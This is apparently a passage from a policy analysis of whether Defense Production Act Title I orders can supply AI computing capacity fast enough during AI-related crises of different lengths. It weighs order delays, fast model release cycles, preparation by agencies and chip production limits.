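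Models also change quickly within the United States. If an agency had started a 49-day process when Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, it would have received its computing power on July 28. By then the government had withdrawn and restored Fable 5, and OpenAI had previewed GPT-5.6 and received clearance for a broad launch. Because an order for one named model could go out of date during such a process, the agency should order accelerator capacity and choose the model when the machines are ready.

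AI could also shorten some of the delay. Agents could draft contracts, compare suppliers and adapt software to different chips, perhaps cutting the 21-day changeover to a few days. They could do much less to speed up a cabinet secretary's decision or the manufacture of a processor, which takes three months.

### Crises lasting hours, weeks or months

If AI systems were attacking banks and the worst damage came in the first 12 hours, even an order that took five days would arrive too late. Officials would have to use computing power they already controlled or ask companies to volunteer some. A rated order could still help with repairs afterward.

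In a four-week crisis, a prepared agency could have cloud capacity for more than three weeks, while an unprepared agency would still be waiting when the crisis ended. Finished servers might arrive in time if they were in stock. Ordering new chips would be pointless unless officials expected another crisis.

Weak encryption is a less urgent problem. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* that the two companies say the flaws their models found pose no immediate threat, and that they plan to switch their own systems by mid-2027. An agency that wanted thousands of AI agents to help update government software could place a cloud order now, wait the full 49 days, and still have several months to use the computing power. Finished servers would probably arrive in time too.

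### Whether preparation is enough

The case for relying on Title I is that most of the delay in getting cloud capacity is avoidable. The preparations that Baker and the National Science and Technology Council proposed would remove much of it. FEMA's export rule and Anthropic's response to the June directive show that officials and companies can act within days.

Others could reply that agencies have known how to prepare since at least 2008, when GAO advised them, but often haven't done it. GAO also found that FEMA struggled to complete its voluntary agreement in time to meaningfully affect the COVID-19 response. FEMA officials partly blamed mandatory waiting periods and asked Congress in 2024 to make them more flexible. These critics could conclude that Title I suits emergencies that last months and that the government needs other powers for faster ones. For example, the Center for American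 Progress wants Congress to consider letting the president temporarily restrict a dangerous model, subject to court review.

The optimists are right about cloud capacity, because the necessary contracts and exercises would be cheap and would not require a new law. Their case is much weaker for chips, because planning by a US agency cannot free a production slot in Taiwan. A power to restrict models could, within hours, stop a company from offering a dangerous model, but it would not supply the accelerators a hospital under attack would need to defend itself.
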